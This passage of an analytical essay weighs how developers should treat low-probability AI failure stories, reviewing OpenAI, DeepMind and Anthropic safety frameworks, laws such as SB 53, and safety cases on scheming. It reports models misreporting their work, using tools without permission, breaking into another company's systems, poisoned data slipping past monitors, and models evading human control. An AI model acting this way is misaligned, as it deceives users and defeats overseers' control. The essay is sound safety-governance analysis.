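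A developer who dismisses a 1% story as Pascal's mugging is therefore misusing the term, because the story is ten times as likely as the largest risk in Lewis's everyday range. A one-in-a-million story is at the bottom of that range, so people's ordinary behaviour gives her some reason to take it seriously but doesn't show how much she should spend on it.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* questions how much the everyday examples prove. Drivers wear seat belts to reduce their overall risk from driving, which is much larger than the risk of any one trip. If the chance of a fatal crash is one in a million per trip, someone who makes 40,000 trips in her life faces a 4% risk. So her seat belt use doesn't show that people would make large sacrifices to avoid a single one-in-a-million risk. Aviation standards also address a risk that adds up over many flights. If airliners fly 50 million hours a year,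 a failure that occurs once in a billion hours will cause a crash about every 20 years.

### A mechanism or only a possibility

The same low probability can be based on a lot of evidence or very little. Lundgren and Stefánsson compare a coin that someone has shown to be fair with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. The chance of heads is 50% for both, but we know much more about the first coin.

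Suppose a developer gives two failure stories a probability of one in a million each. In the first, a hostile contractor submits poisoned training data, the data filter misses it, and the deployed system's monitor misses the resulting behaviour. She has measured a 1% rate for each step and has reason to think the steps are independent. In the second, an alien civilisation has hidden instructions in the training data. She has no evidence for this and avoided saying zero only because she can't disprove it, so she could just as easily have said one in a trillion.

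The difference matters because the cost formula depends on r, the share of the risk that an answer removes. If the developer improves the filter so that it misses only 0.1% of the poisoned data, r is 90% and the probability of the poisoning story falls to one in 10 million. She can't estimate r for the alien story because she doesn't know which changes would make the instructions fail. The aliens might have hidden instructions that prevent a catastrophe, so the possible effects of deleting suspicious data roughly cancel, as they do for the dropped pencil. They don't cancel for the human simulator, because a reporter that copies human mistakes is much more likely to hide a theft than to prevent one.

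A plausible mechanism also limits how low a credible estimate of a story's probability can be. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can learn to reason about chances of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. If a developer gives a story with a plausible mechanism a one-in-a-billion chance, the chance of a mistake in her argument will usually be much larger.

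Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, would let people ignore a possibility if it is abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. A particular ticket winning a lottery is very unlikely but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. A mugger with magic powers would be extremely abnormal, but a model that learns to give answers people like after training that rewards such answers would not be. Smith's rule therefore gives a developer no easy way to dismiss the human simulator. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against this version too. Smith replies to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests ways to modify the theory.

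A story can also lack a mechanism only because nobody has worked one out yet. Shah's story about an overlooked circumstance leaves the circumstance unspecified, but developers often overlook things. The developer therefore has good reason to think something like it could happen, and she can't treat it like the alien instructions.

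## Where do laboratories and laws draw the line now?

California's law on frontier AI, the European Union's code of practice and OpenAI's published rules don't give a probability below which a developer may ignore a failure story. All three use words such as "plausible", "foreseeable" and "acceptable", and apply them to whole categories of danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than to individual stories. Developers mostly decide for themselves what the words mean.

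### Which dangers count

OpenAI's vocabulary is the closest to Christiano's. Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for preparing for dangerous capabilities, the company tracks a capability if the risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A risk is plausible if someone can state a causal pathway and a threat scenario that end in severe harm. Most stories that satisfy Christiano would pass this part of the test because they already explain how the harm follows, and neither test requires an estimate of how likely the story is.

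The other four conditions exclude more. Ordinary tests can't measure the danger of the human simulator, for example. In 2025, OpenAI put sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards on a separate list of research categories, which it thought could lead to severe harm but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. So even a likely danger can be left off the tracked list because nobody knows how to measure it.

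The harm also has to be very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are at least 20 times higher for deaths and more than 100 times higher for money. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework reflects its own evolving practices and may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. When it announced the newer document,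 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer framework also has a category for loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Most failure stories about alignment end there. OpenAI divides the category into three tiers. A model in the first tier deceives people only in narrow scenarios that prompt it to. A model in the second can reliably evade detection and hide flaws in software that get past expert review. In the third, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

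The tiers describe what a model could do. In the notation P(F | C), they help a developer decide whether C holds, that is, whether the system is capable enough for the story to matter. But she still has to estimate the chance of F.

### What the laws add

OpenAI's phrase "foreseeable and material" follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which uses it to define catastrophic risk. On an ordinary reading, hidden instructions from an alien civilisation are not foreseeable, but the human simulator is, because researchers published the story in 2021. Shah's overlooked circumstance is harder to classify because developers can foresee that they will overlook something but not what it will be.

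"Material" is vaguer still. A 1% chance that everyone dies would surely count as material. A one-in-a-million chance, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, might count if the word refers to expected deaths, but probably not if it refers to likelihood alone.

The law gives developers little reason to be precise. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, although the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A company that promises only "acceptable" risk can deny breaking its promise more easily than one that promises to keep the probability of every failure story below 0.1%. The fine is also small next to the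 $100 million repair considered earlier.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. In the part of its document on accepting risk, for example, OpenAI sets its own risk tiers, adds "appropriate safety margins", and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

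A developer who took that last duty seriously would write down many of the same things as a breaker. But the duty covers only reasonably foreseeable conditions, and she could list a condition without answering it. OpenAI's safeguards have to be "proportionate to the level of risk", which is a looser duty than Britain's requirement to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

### What "acceptable" means

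OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced that risk enough. It considers "the scale and probability of harm", and says it estimates both for loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It doesn't publish the probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

OpenAI's firmest practice concerns uncertainty about what a model can do. It has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence. In August 2026 it took a similar approach to Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness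 Framework.

If there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and a 5% chance that the safeguards fail if it has, the risk is 0.5%. A developer who assumes that the model has crossed the threshold works with 5% instead, and may decide that she needs better safeguards. This assumption resembles ARC's rule that the builder loses when nobody knows whether the breaker is right. But OpenAI makes this assumption only about the model's abilities, and gives no equivalent rule for judging whether the safeguards would fail.

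Other companies are no clearer. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, twelve companies have published a policy for keeping the risks from their most advanced models at an acceptable level. Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

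Most of the twelve also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, a serious gap for anyone who worries about failures missing from a list. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry's standards fall together. A company that copied the best practice of each of the others would still score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, so some may be more or less careful in practice than their policies suggest.

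Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%. It also publishes risk reports on its own models, and a pilot report from the summer of 2025 judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low but not negligible. Readers can use these words to rank one model against another, but not to tell whether a model meets a 1% bar or a 0.01% bar, because one reader may take "very low" to mean one in 1,000 and another one in a million. Anthropic's policy didn't resolve this ambiguity, since it too scored below 25% on defining a tolerable level of risk.

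### An outside review of a safety case

A safety case should let outsiders follow the reasoning from the evidence to a verdict of "acceptable". Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

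*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by Barrett and five colleagues that took about four person-months. They had much less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic in its earlier reviews of two of Anthropic's risk reports. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for stating its argument unusually clearly.

The reviewers then looked for an analysis of how critical the system was. Safety engineers consider this a basic step before deciding how rigorous to be, because a fault that could kill somebody demands much stronger evidence than one that causes minor inconvenience. DeepMind had provided no such analysis. It hadn't defined severe harm either, so the reviewers used their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

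They judged criticality by three things:

- The harm would be severe by definition.
- Exposure could be high, because "internal deployment" might include work on Google products such as Search and Android.
- People might not be able to control the model, as DeepMind itself acknowledged.

All three pointed to a system that needs rigorous evidence. The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked the relevant stealth and awareness in real use.

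They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. Neither case involved concealment. The CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, though the Knight Capital loss doesn't. Because the claim is that such harm can't happen without great stealth, one real case is enough to refute it, however unlikely a repeat may be.

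DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters, which it called important, but it expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the risk from these defeaters nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They would allow a defeater to remain if somebody had assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. Under this standard, a developer must estimate the probability of every failure story it leaves unanswered, however unlikely it seems.

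The reviewers graded the evidence in words, such as "weak confirmation", rather than numbers, because they thought that any figures would be highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, and wrote that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

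### One chance in 10,000

Some of the same people then tried to write a safety case with a number in it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software.

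According to the case, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Harm is unacceptable if it kills anyone, causes more than one casualty or costs more than $10 million. RobotCorp counts harm over the whole lifetime of the products the agent helps make. The authors treat the 1 in 10,000 limit as a risk budget and divide it among the possible causes.

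| Source of harm | Highest probability over three months | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 | The authors give no derivation for the figure |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to another safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another safety case |
| Scheming by the agent, all routes | 1 in 40,000 | Split into the two routes below |
| Scheming through the robots' software | 1 in 40,000 | Worked out in detail, but without evidence for the new controls |
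| Scheming through RobotCorp's other systems | None set | Outline only |

The limits can be added together because each possible harm belongs to only one branch. A harm with several causes goes to the branch for its main cause. The paper lists as a defeater that nobody has tested this rule on mixed cases, such as an accident that an employee and a scheming agent both contribute to.

The software route uses the whole risk allowance for scheming, which leaves nothing for the other route. If the other route had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the total risk from scheming could reach about 1 in 29,000, which is over the limit. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet divided the allowance between the two routes.

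Even so, a numerical budget can be demanding. A scheming story with a 1% chance of coming true within the three months would carry 400 times the allowed risk of 1 in 40,000. RobotCorp also couldn't confirm that it was within the budget by watching the agent at work. To be 95% confident that the risk of scheming is below 1 in 40,000, it would need about 120,000 three-month deployments without a failure.

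The case therefore relies on argument. It assumes that the agent is misaligned, so P(M | C) in the earlier formula is 1 and the rest depends on whether the agent can get past the checks. The agent is assumed to write code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, to have read the whole codebase and review process, and to be able to spread an attack over many small changes. The case sets one limit on the agent, as cryptographers do for an eavesdropper, by assuming that it can't alter the systems that test its code. Several different tools and two human reviewers check important changes, and physical limits on the robots should prevent injuries if bad code gets through.

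The case lists 18 defeaters, each with a status and a severity rating but no probability. The authors dealt with one by changing the design. They had borrowed DeepMind's assumption that oversight that works on human employees also works on AI, but they found no evidence for it and replaced it with stricter checks on the agent's code.

The other 17 remain unresolved. One is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that working with the agent may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee. The authors rate this one high in severity and say that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it. It resembles Shah's story because it identifies a gap but not the specific failure that would result. The authors also list, at moderate severity, the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target.

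Comparing the case with British guidance on human insiders revealed failure stories that the case had left out, such as the agent manipulating employees or helping an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems.

Barrett and colleagues responded to the open defeaters by changing the decision that RobotCorp faced. RobotCorp would decide only whether to pay for the controls and tests that might later justify deploying the agent, not whether to deploy it. The case doesn't claim that the agent is safe now. An unanswered story therefore blocks deployment but not further work, which fits the view that researchers, trainers and deployers face different decisions.

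### Failures that have already happened

A critic with a hypothetical failure story has to persuade people that its first steps are likely enough to matter. If testers watch a model take those steps, the developer does not need to be persuaded that they are likely. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised concerns about the model's behaviour in tests.

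Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

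Neither finding shows that the model would have caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of that risk. It compared the model with an earlier one instead of with a limit on total risk, so the decision doesn't show what probability OpenAI would have accepted. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by stopping, since it hoped to train the same base model further and build later versions from it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

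An earlier incident shows why a developer shouldn't rely only on the failures she has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on long tasks, which OpenAI first released to a limited group inside the company. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Nobody needed to estimate the probability of these failures, but employees had to encounter them first, so this approach, like a regret guarantee, doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

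OpenAI sometimes acts before a danger has fully appeared. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that during the August hold on its largest training run, the company used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". But the hold followed both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders can't tell whether the evidence about Astra would have led to the hold on its own. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework by then, and that much of the document dates from 2023.

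In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

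Most of the guidelines target problems that developers have already seen. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments where models train) to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. This last guideline comes closest to a numerical rule for a story about deception, but its limit applies to a measurable warning sign rather than to the story's probability. The guidelines cover only training, so they include no rule for when a story should stop deployment.

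By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It had stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training because it couldn't yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm. It also used teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the sealed systems. As in the RobotCorp case, these precautions don't depend on an estimate of how likely the model is to be misaligned.

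InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed a common rule requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. Developers would have to show that the model is safe enough, so critics would no longer have to show that a failure story is probable. The rule's effect would depend on what counts as adequate. For the first level, OpenAI suggests judging mainly whether people can still monitor what the models do.

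Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Because the alignment scheme works in that story, a developer can't answer it by improving the scheme's training method. They propose limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raising the limit as confidence in safety techniques grows.

The proposal would set its limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.
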